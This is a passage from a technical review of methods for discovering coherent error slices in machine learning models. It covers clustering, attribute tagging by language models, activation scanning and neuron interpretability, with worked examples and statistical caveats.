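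The difference may be small, though, and the group may be rare. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small groups even when they were well separated. GEORGE therefore divides each class into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out those that look spurious. It chooses the number of clusters with a silhouette score, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then uses the clusters to train a new model that performs as well as possible on the cluster where it does worst.

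GEORGE clusters each class separately, so it cannot find a problem that covers several classes. When d'Eon and colleagues ran it on a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the photographs in each high-loss cluster shared a label but little else.

Their own method, Spotlight, searches for one region at a time and can cross class boundaries. It gives each example a weight that falls with distance from a movable centre:

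weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

A larger τ (tau) makes the spotlight narrower. The program moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a chosen minimum. Without this minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst example. With 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a minimum of 2%, it must cover at least 1,000 of them, and more if some have weights below 1. The program starts with the spotlight over the whole dataset and gradually lets it contract. To find another region, it lowers the losses of the examples already covered and searches again.

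On the faces, successive spotlights picked out side views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces, among others. On the Amazon reviews, the first picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. d'Eon and colleagues found these patterns by looking at the images and, for the reviews, by listing unusually frequent words. They describe their results on chest X-rays and question answering as more ambiguous. Spotlight also cannot separate missed cars from false alarms, because both have a high loss.

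Another option is to add the loss to each embedding as one more number before clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because the loss had too little influence among so many other numbers. Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot reduces this problem by first reducing the activations to two dimensions. For each class, it scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a small weight, as a third coordinate. It then fits Gaussian groups, choosing their number with a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra groups.

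PlaneSpot ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group with 60 errors among 300 images scores 0.2 × 60 = 12, one with 20 errors among 40 images scores 10, and one with 8 errors among 8 images scores 8. Large groups can therefore rank first even if their error rates are modest.

### Wrong for the same reason

Two photographs can look alike even though the model fails on them for different reasons. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) therefore define a coherent slice as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples affect them in similar ways. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on each test example would change if developers removed a given training example and retrained the model. Listing these estimates for every training example would produce a very long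 list for each test example, so the program calculates a compressed version instead, usually of 100 numbers. It then groups the test examples with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

In a simplified version that considers only the model's last layer, the similarity of two examples is a product of two parts:

similarity = (*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x* · *x*′)

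Here *x* stands for an example's activations, *y* for the correct answer and *p* for the model's probabilities, and the dots are dot products. Take a car to which the model gives a probability of only 10% of being a car. The correct answer is (1, 0) and the model's output is (0.1, 0.9), so *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9). The first part of the product is then:

- 1.62 with another car that the model misses just as badly
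- 0.18 with a car that it recognises with 90% confidence
- −1.62 with a false alarm of 90% confidence

If their activations are similar, the missed cars therefore end up together and away from the false alarms, without any γ to set.

Errors with a shared cause do not always form a slice that is easy to describe. In one ImageNet slice, the model often misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. InfEmbed can list the training images that most harmed the model's predictions on a slice. Here they all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a snake, but the user still has to notice that. InfEmbed also needs access to the training data and the model's internals, so an outside auditor who can only see predictions could use Domino but not InfEmbed.

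### Rewarding neighbours directly

In the methods above, coherence is a by-product of how the program forms its groups. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, made it part of the goal. Their method, MCSD, links each example to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding and chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each example, so as to maximise:

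Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ × linkᵢⱼ

A link counts as 1 if *j* is among the ten nearest neighbours of *i*, and 0 otherwise. The weights can add up to at most a set share of the data, typically 1% or 5%, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. Suppose one photograph has a loss of 3 and no links to the slice, while another has a loss of 0.5 and four links. With λ (lambda) at 0.5, the first adds 3 to the total and the second adds 2.5. With λ at 1, the second adds 4.5 and is the better choice. A slice can therefore include correct predictions that lie among the errors. It can also be long or curved, since each member only has to be close to some of the others.

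Yu and colleagues measure compactness as the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. They tested a model that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities and looked only at people who do have blond hair, of whom it recognised 76.4%:

| λ | Accuracy in the slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| 2.0 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
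| 3.0 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

As λ rose from 0.8 to 2, the slice became more compact and its error rate less extreme. The first row does not fit this pattern, perhaps because Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by training a classifier to recognise the slice and applying it to new images. A slice of scattered errors may have given the classifier little to learn. With λ at 2, all the sample images they show from the slice are of men.

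They also use compactness to compare methods, which favours MCSD because it is the only one designed to maximise compactness, although MCSD also did best in their tests with planted failures. MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it works for tasks other than classification. With a model that detects objects in driving scenes, it found slices of pedestrians and traffic lights photographed at night.

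### Embeddings and settings

Whether a group of errors forms a compact cluster can depend on the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues found planted failures in photographs more reliably with CLIP than with the tested model's own activations. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading cue, probably because its activations then contain information about that cue. With computer-drawn shapes, however, Plumb and colleagues found that Domino did better with the model's activations than with CLIP, perhaps because CLIP had learned from photographs on the web. *HiBug2* points out that, even for photographs, CLIP's embeddings mix many properties together, which makes it hard to group images by the property that matters for a particular task.

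For object detectors, one must also decide how much of the image to embed. *VISLIX* (2025) combines an embedding of the detected object with one of its surroundings, because the surroundings may help explain the error.

A method can miss a failure because of its clustering step, even when the embedding separates that failure from others. Plumb and colleagues found that all four methods they tested often merged several planted failures into one group. They inspected PlaneSpot's map in ten of the worst cases, and in eight of them the failures were easy to tell apart by eye.

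More clusters would help to separate different failures, but could also split a single failure. *CB-SLICE* (2026) treats small, uniform slices as an advantage because they can reveal distinct problems within a broad one. Plumb and colleagues warn that such slices can mislead users. For example, if a model does badly on everyone who wears glasses but the program shows only men with glasses, the user may wrongly conclude that the model is biased by gender.

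A variant of InfEmbed repeatedly splits the data until it finds slices below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size, so the user doesn't have to set the number of clusters. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with limits of 40% accuracy and 25 images, it returned 25 slices. These limits are easier to understand than a number of clusters, but the user still has to pick them.

Small changes in a setting can greatly affect how many failures a method finds. In tests by Plumb and colleagues on 20 models with planted failures, Spotlight found 88% of the failures with a minimum weight of 1% or 2%, but only about half with 0.5% or 4%. Results for broad failures and for narrowly defined ones also differed considerably between the 1% and 2% settings, so a model with both kinds may have no single best setting.

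Plumb and colleagues could tune the methods because they had planted the failures themselves, but a developer with an ordinary model doesn't know its failures in advance. For MCSD, Yu and colleagues instead run the search on half of the validation data and measure the slice on the other half. They choose the λ that gives the most compact slice, provided that the slice's accuracy is well below the overall accuracy (by 15 percentage points for image classifiers). This requires no known failures, but it assumes that examples close together in the embedding will seem coherent to a person.

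Eyuboglu and colleagues let the user choose γ. They suggest lowering it if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the model performs too well on them. An analyst who follows this advice searches the same errors again with each new setting, which increases the risk of finding a group that only looks meaningful.

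## Letting language models and named concepts propose subsets

Clustering methods find a slice first and name it afterwards. A program can instead start with a description, such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person", and then find the examples that fit it. A language model can write the descriptions, and a model that handles both images and text can match them to photographs, so nobody has to annotate the data by hand. A developer who doubts a slice can collect new examples that fit its description.

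### Building a table of attributes

The attributes that *HiBug2* generates for photographs cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including its lighting and sharpness. OpenAI's GPT models do most of the work:

1. GPT compares pairs of images and names properties on which they differ. It also answers prompts about the task, such as which properties could blur the boundary between two similar classes.
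2. For each attribute, GPT lists possible tags, such as "sitting" and "standing" for pose, and adds others after looking at a sample of the images.
3. GPT gives every image one tag for each attribute.
4. The program combines tags level by level and drops any combination with fewer than ten images.
5. It removes slices on which the tested model does better than on a more general version, and ranks the rest from worst to best.

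Tagging accounts for over 95% of the running time. With 50 requests running in parallel, 10,000 images take about half an hour.

The team tested three classifiers on 4,250 photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They kept slices defined by three tags where a model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. This left 1,086 slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. Some are informative. For example, BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the photograph contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

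With so many slices and so few photographs, the slices must overlap a lot. In one experiment, the team retrained ResNet18 on 20 more photographs of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. It also rose slightly on slices that shared one of the tags, from 84.0% to 86.2%, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices that shared none. The team concludes that separate slices may reflect the same fault.

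Some of the 1,086 may not be faults, because HiBug2 has no significance test and its minimum of ten images is too small to rule out chance. Still, the worst slices carry some information as a group. Adding 500 training images that matched them raised ResNet18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the LADDER method with HiBug2 because both generate attributes and then look for those with high error rates. LADDER scores how similar each image is to a slice's description. To repair a model, it trains a separate classifier for each slice on the most and least similar images, then combines the classifiers' predictions. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the repaired model had an accuracy of 89.6% on the worst group, compared with 90.4% for GH-ESD. Both figures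 varied by more than a percentage point between runs, so the difference is weak evidence that GH-ESD is better.

### Phrases about single objects

GH-ESD describes single objects in an image with whole phrases, because tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" leave out what is hiding the bicycle, and no simple tag describes a dumpster that looks like a truck. A language model writes some of the phrases from a short description of the task. It writes the others from properties that recur when a vision-language model captions regions of sample images.

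The vision-language model then judges whether each object fits each phrase. GH-ESD uses the raw scores that this model gives to the words "yes" and "no":

match = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The formula converts raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" into a match score of 0.88. On part of the benchmark, it achieved an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for asking the model for a number.

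If a phrase describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as objects match the phrase more closely. GH-ESD takes the objects with a match score above 0.5, sorts them by score and slides a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors. It keeps the phrase if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which would mean that the error rate rises by more than 20 percentage points if the score goes from 0 to 1.

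Choosing the steepest window makes this test easy to pass by chance, because a window can hold as few as five objects. Suppose five objects have matches of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the model fails on two of them at random. In four of the ten arrangements, the slope is 1 or more, at least five times the threshold. A long list contains many such windows. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that protects better against chance findings, because it requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. It found real slices about as well as the original, and its results remained stable when they corrected for the number of phrases.

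To compare methods, they built a benchmark from over 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 42 slices after studying the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. For each real slice, the main measure, precision@10, is the share of the ten best-matching examples in the closest reported slice that belong to the real slice. On the 21 slices for object detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63.

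GH-ESD also needed far fewer descriptions:

| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions reported | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share that correspond to a real slice | 74% | 36% |
| Share of real slices found | 90% | 71% |

The last two rows depend on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The same model wrote GH-ESD's phrases, so it may have favoured its own wording. The benchmark also leaves out much of the difficulty of ordinary data, because the researchers replaced the models' predictions outside the defined slices with the right answers. This removed the scattered errors that lead to false findings.

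### Slices from the model's own concepts

The descriptions in HiBug2 and GH-ESD come from outside the tested model, so they can match its errors without explaining them. *CB-SLICE* avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict whether named concepts such as "medium size" or "lake background" are present, and then predict the class from those concepts alone.

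CB-SLICE takes the validation examples that the model got wrong and estimates how much each concept matters to the prediction:

importance = (1 − *c*) × KL(absent, current) + *c* × KL(present, current)

Here *c* is the model's probability that the concept is present, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula compares the current class probabilities with those the model would give with the concept set to "absent" or "present", so a concept that doesn't affect them scores zero. Suppose the model gives "waterbird" 80%, which would fall to 30% without the concept and rise to 90% with it. The divergences are 0.58 and 0.04, so if *c* is 0.8, the importance is about 0.15.

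The program keeps the most important concepts for each class and clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. Extra terms in the calculation favour slices whose members share both true and predicted concepts. To describe a slice, the program finds the concepts that, if changed, would most affect whether an example belongs to it.

In one slice, the model mistook landbirds on water for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of birds with the "medium size" label are waterbirds. The water background doesn't fully explain the mistake, since the model recognised about 80% of landbirds on water. In other slices, the model gets every concept right but the class wrong, which usually means that the combination of concepts was rare in training. For example, a model learned to add pairs of handwritten digits from data in which most pairs of 1s were red.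 When the 1s were not red, it could still read them but failed to add them up.

On four datasets with known problem groups, CB-SLICE's precision@10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. It beat Domino, HiBug2 and the other methods in every comparison except one, where it tied with GEORGE. These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on Waterbirds in the CB-SLICE evaluation, but 1.00 in the GH-ESD comparison, which took the figure from earlier work. The CB-SLICE evaluation used new validation data drawn from the training set, where the mismatched birds are rare, and an automatically chosen number of slices for Domino.

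CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and concept labels complete enough to describe the failures. It clusters only errors, so its slices have no error rate. To learn whether the model does worse on birds described as "medium size, lake" than on other birds, an analyst still has to find the birds that fit this description and that the model classified correctly.

### When the tested model is a language model

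When researchers asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, it wrongly answered "Montreal". This could be a single mistake or part of a wider tendency to confuse cold places with northern ones. Active Slice Discovery, a method by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the GH-ESD team), is meant to find such patterns while having a person label only some of the errors. A small classifier learns from these labels and extends them to the rest of the data. The method worked best when the person was next given the examples on which the classifier was least certain.

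The classifier works from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, either directly or after a second network has converted them into a longer list of mostly zeros. The team tested it on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset:

| Input for the "disagree" slice | Classifier | Labels used | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Neural network | 250 of 12,504 | 85.8% |
| Activations | Linear | 3,500 | 81.0% |
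| Converted activations | Neural network | 1,460 of 12,416 | 82.2% |
| Converted activations | Linear | 1,000 | 83.0% |

These are the highest test accuracies each set-up reached, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. They are also hard to interpret without knowing the size of each slice. If a fifth of the comments belonged to a slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. Slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", needed only a few hundred labels, probably because certain words identify them. All of these slices already existed in the dataset, so the experiment tested how well the method extends a known slice, not whether it can help find a new one.

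A fixed dataset may contain few examples of a given weakness. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, therefore generate new questions. Their program starts from questions that the tested model got wrong. A language model then writes either a close variant of an earlier question or a question on a topic not yet covered, using web search and Python to work out the correct answer. To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each one a score:

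score = failures / visits + β × √(ln(parent's visits) / visits)

Each new question generated from a question or its descendants counts as a visit to that question, and a visit is a failure if the tested model answers wrongly. Suppose the parent has 20 visits and β is 0.5. A question with 6 failures in 10 visits scores 0.87. One with 1 failure in 2 visits scores 1.11 and goes first because less is known about it.

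The program then clusters the failures, using both the question and a description of the mistake. A language model summarises each cluster from typical and borderline failures, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. This produced 11 clusters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 2 and 4 respectively from failures on existing benchmarks. Huang and colleagues give the share of failures that did not fit into any cluster for five models, and it ranged from 32% to 51%.

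Across five starting benchmarks, 12 models got 31% to 90% of the generated questions wrong. The search concentrates on the models' weak spots, so these figures do not estimate how often they fail in general. Some failures may also be mistakes in the answer key. Five annotators rated the reference answers correct 93.6% of the time. If 6 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and a model marked wrong on 31 of the questions gave the true answer to those 6, then 6 of its 31 apparent failures are correct answers.

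*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the questions of an existing benchmark in a tree. A language model names the skill that each question requires, and the program groups similar skills, then splits each group repeatedly until it reaches single questions. The language model then summarises each group, working upwards from the bottom of the tree. A branch for algebra might contain smaller branches for arithmetic and abstract algebra.

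At each branch, a binomial test checks whether the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 60% and a branch of 20 questions, 7 correct answers would be significantly low at the 5% level, but 8 would not. EvalTree reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak. If the model is bad at abstract algebra and good at arithmetic, EvalTree reports abstract algebra instead of algebra. Zeng and colleagues state that they do not correct for the number of branches tested, and suggest that users allow for this when choosing the threshold.

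The EvalTree paper used one part of each benchmark to find weaknesses and another part to measure them. On mathematics questions and on real users' requests, the tested models did worse on the weaknesses EvalTree found than on those found by two other methods. Training one model on questions written to target these weaknesses raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark 2.5 times as much as training it on questions written for mathematics in general.

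A statistically solid weakness can still be misleading. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

### A search that nobody can count

EvalTree builds its tree from the questions and their correct solutions before using the tested model's results, so the number of branches is known and an analyst could correct for it. TextDiff, a method that Zeng and colleagues compared with EvalTree, shows a language model some questions that the tested model got wrong and some that it got right. The language model lists weaknesses that might explain the difference, and TextDiff keeps those on which the tested model's accuracy is lowest.

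Suppose the language model reads 20 failures and 20 successes and proposes "questions that mention a month". Eight failures mention one, but only two successes do. For a property named in advance, a gap at least this large in this direction has a probability of about 0.03 if months make no difference. But a text has countless properties, and among 200 that are unrelated to failure and as common as months, about six would show such a gap by chance. The language model has read all 40 questions and reports only the property that stood out. Methods that correct for the number of tests need to know how many properties it compared, but nobody can tell whether it effectively compared two or two thousand, and the model could not give a reliable number.

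HiBug2 generates far more slices, but its program can count them. GPT may also have considered attributes that it never wrote down. Leaving them out does no harm if GPT had no information about where the tested model failed, because only a choice guided by the errors favours chance patterns.

The usual safeguard is to propose subsets using one part of the data and test them on another. The language model reads half of the results and writes, say, twenty descriptions. The analyst then measures the tested model on each described subset in the other half, which the language model has never seen. This requires only twenty tests, however many properties the language model considered, and an accidental pattern in the first half would recur in the second only by chance. The method works only if the descriptions stay fixed, because rewording one after seeing the second half's results starts a new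 search.

The proposer can also work without seeing any errors. In one variant of *HiBug2*, GPT predicts difficult slices from the task and the list of tags, without information about the tested model. The tested models did 18% to 27% worse on these slices than overall. In GH-ESD, the phrases written from general knowledge reached a precision@10 of 0.62 on their own, compared with 0.73 for the full method. However, the prompt can reveal the failure that the method is supposed to find. For Waterbirds, the GH-ESD prompt included the fact that the birds had been cut out and placed on different backgrounds, which is the source of the known failure. GH-ESD's perfect score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that it can discover unknown problems.

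### Labels that follow the errors

Separate data does not help if the model that assigns examples to descriptions makes systematic mistakes. *HiBug2* reports few problems with GPT's tags but gives no measured error rate. It argues that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random, since they would mostly make real differences look smaller. But they may not be random, because an image that is hard for the tested model may also be hard for the tagger.

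Imagine 1,000 photographs of bears, of which 200 are blurred. The tested model is wrong on 10% of the clear photographs and 40% of the blurred ones. Half the bears in each group are holding something, which makes no difference to the model. The tagger is always right about the clear photographs, but it cannot see the object in the blurred ones and tags them all "not holding item":

| | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
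|---|---|---|---|
| Truly holding an item | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| Truly not holding one | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| Tagged "holding item" | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Tagged "not holding item" | 600 | 120 | 20% |

The tags make the error rate look twice as high for bears that seem to hold nothing, although the real difference is zero. The gap would easily pass a significance test, and it would appear again in new photographs if the same tagger labelled them. GH-ESD's trend test could fail in the same way if the vision-language model gives higher match scores for "partly hidden" to objects that are merely blurred.

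People can check for this by labelling a sample of the images themselves, including some that the tested model got right and some that it got wrong. If the tagger makes more mistakes on the images the model got wrong, the slice may reflect the tagger's errors rather than the property it is named after.

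## Proposing subsets from a model's activations

A network produces activations for every input, so a program can compare subsets by their activations without a tagger or knowing which predictions were wrong. To suggest phrases as the Facebook engineer wanted ActiVis to do, the program needs a measure of similarity, and reasonable measures can rank the same phrases differently.

### Measuring similarity

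For each subset, the program averages every neuron's activation over the members. The result is the subset's mean activation vector, a list with one number per neuron. Three common ways to compare this vector with that of a reference class are:

- **Cosine similarity:** the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the proportions between the neurons, so doubling every activation changes nothing.
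- **Distance:** the square root of the summed squared differences.
- **Standardised difference:** for each neuron, the subset's mean minus the class's mean, divided by the neuron's standard deviation within the class.

Suppose that number questions have mean activations of 6, 3 and 0 on three neurons, with standard deviations of 4, 2 and 0.2. The program compares three phrases with them:

| | "how many" | "what is" | "per cent" |
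|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activations | 12, 6, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 6, 3, 0.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| Distance | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Standardised differences | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |

The most similar phrase is different under each measure. It is "how many" under cosine similarity, because that phrase activates the same neurons twice as strongly, and "per cent" under distance. Under the largest standardised difference it is "what is", which differs only in a neuron that varies a lot anyway. "Per cent" is the most unusual phrase under that measure, because the third neuron's activation hardly ever changes. None of the three measures accounts for how much a neuron affects the model's answer.

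Cosine similarity also depends on neurons that have nothing to do with the question. Adding a fourth neuron that outputs 20 for every input changes the three similarities to 0.96, 0.98 and nearly 1.00, which moves "how many" from first place to last. Subtracting each neuron's average over the whole dataset before the comparison removes this effect. Overlap between the subset and the class also distorts the similarity. Many questions with "how many" are number questions, so unless the program leaves them out of the class average, it partly compares the subset with itself.

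Small subsets are a bigger problem. The mean of ten randomly chosen questions will usually differ a little from the class mean on every neuron. Among 100 independent neurons, the largest difference will typically be about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by the usual rule of thumb.

A significance test accounts for the number of questions but not for how many tests the program runs. With 100 neurons and 200 phrases, it runs 20,000 tests. If no phrase had any real effect, about 1,000 of these tests would still give a p-value below 0.05. The smallest p-value would be around 0.00005, and that result would be at the top of a list sorted by p-value. Chance findings also tend to come in groups, because many neurons respond alike and many phrases occur in the same questions. An analyst might see eight neurons react to "per cent" and count them as eight pieces of evidence, although the same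 few odd questions could have caused all eight reactions.

### Scanning for the most unusual group

Subset scanning looks for a group of inputs and a group of neurons at the same time, so nobody has to supply phrases. Researchers had already used it to find places with signs of a disease outbreak, among other things (*Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, 2021). Akinwande, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues applied it to a speech recogniser to detect recordings altered to fool the recogniser (*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, 2020).

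The program first runs the network on normal inputs and records every neuron's activations. For each test input and neuron, it then calculates an empirical p-value, which is the share of normal inputs that activated the neuron more strongly than the test input did. If 12 of 1,000 normal inputs did, the p-value is 0.012. Normal test inputs should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% should fall below 0.05.

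A scan statistic measures how far a group exceeds this expectation. A common choice, the Berk–Jones statistic, is:

score = *N* × [*q* × ln(*q* / α) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − α))]

Here *N* is the number of p-values in the group (inputs times neurons), α is a threshold such as 0.05, and *q* is the share of p-values below it. The program considers only groups where *q* is higher than α. Ten inputs and 20 neurons give 200 p-values, and if 40 are below 0.05, the score is 28. Four inputs and five neurons give 20 p-values, and if 12 are below 0.05, the score is only 23, although the share is three times as high. As in SliceLine, a large group can outrank a small one that is more extreme.

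Trying every group would be impossible, since 100 images alone can form about 10³⁰ subsets. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021), which looks for computer-generated images, avoids this by holding the neurons and the threshold fixed and sorting the images by their share of small p-values. The best subset for those neurons and that threshold always consists of the images at the top of the list, so the program has to check only 100 subsets. It then fixes those images and chooses the best neurons in the same way, and alternates between the two steps until the score stops rising. The resulting group may not be the best overall, even though neither step can improve it, so the program repeats the search from several random starting points.

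A scan returns its most extreme group even when every input is normal, so the highest score does not prove that anything is wrong. The analyst also needs to know how high scans of normal inputs usually score. The statistic counts neurons that respond alike as separate evidence, and the p-value as defined above ignores unusually low activations.

In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), the scan compares test sentences, some of which may be false, with normal reference sentences, so nobody has to label the false ones in advance. But the scan finds whatever differs from the reference data. If the reference sentences are about geography and some test sentences are about medicine, it may return the medical ones, whether or not they are true. As with clustering, someone still has to work out what the returned sentences have in common.

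### Clustering the reasons for a prediction

A network's activations do not directly show which parts of an image led to its answer. A model might recognise trains by the engine in most photographs and by the rails in others. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find such differences. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people.

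SpRAy starts by making a relevance map for each image using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. SpRAy then shrinks the maps to the same small size and links each one to those most like it. Next, it applies spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups are rarely so separate, so SpRAy looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

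An analyst can then look at one group of trains with relevance on the engine and another with relevance on the rails, without reading thousands of maps. For a dataset with many classes, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how far apart a class's clusters are compared with their spread, so that the analyst can start with the most divided classes. Trains seen from the front and from the side might also form two clusters, so a high score does not mean that the model relies on something it should not. The program compares maps by position, so it should find a logo that is always in the same corner more easily than one that moves around.

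### Comparing datasets with sparse features

Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder as the second network to convert activations in their tests on toxic comments. It learns to produce numbers, called features, from which it can approximately rebuild the activations. Each feature is zero for most texts, so a program can compare two datasets by counting how many texts in each make a given feature nonzero.

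If a feature is active in 120 of 1,000 complaints and 40 of 1,000 other messages, chance alone would be extremely unlikely to produce that difference. Counts of 50 and 32 would just pass a single test at the 5% level, but if 16,000 features were tested, about 800 would pass by chance. An analyst would also have to name each feature by reading some of the texts that activate it, and the name might not fit the rest.

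A sparse autoencoder may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. That makes it more important to know whether a name based on a neuron's strongest activations is reliable.

### One neuron, different patterns

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined this question in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

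Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were about events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people handling objects, such as someone taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A program that suggested subsets from only one of these sources would have found a neat pattern, but the name it gave the neuron would have depended on the source.

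To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or had the highest activations. Some sets came from a random direction, a sum of all 768 numbers with random weights:

| Sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one of 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for one of 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
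| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random mixtures produced clear patterns as often as individual neurons did, so these patterns were not evidence that BERT used individual neurons for particular concepts. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each source covers its own narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could use BERT's activations to identify a sentence's source with high accuracy. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, and their averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

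A few unusual sentences also recurred across neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the team removed these questions, or even the furthest 10%.

The same team ran a test much like the comparison of neurons with phrases. They sorted each source's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. They tested 915 words, giving 702,720 word-neuron pairs. About 1.7% of pairs should show a steady trend by chance, but between 23% and 30% did in each source, so most of these trends were probably not due to chance. Yet only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four sources, or about one in fourteen of those that had one in a given source.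 Some real trends may have failed because the test requires every step to go the same way. Still, the drop suggests that a pattern can have strong statistical support in one dataset and be absent from another, and correcting for the number of tests would not reveal this.

### Neurons with one main job

Recent studies give more reason for optimism about neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated inputs often share a property that people had overlooked. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces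 and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job for a neuron. Cammarata says it changes with how many weak activations are included, and calls it a rough indication. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. For the older model GPT-2 XL, Cammarata puts the share at about 70% of 500 sampled neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

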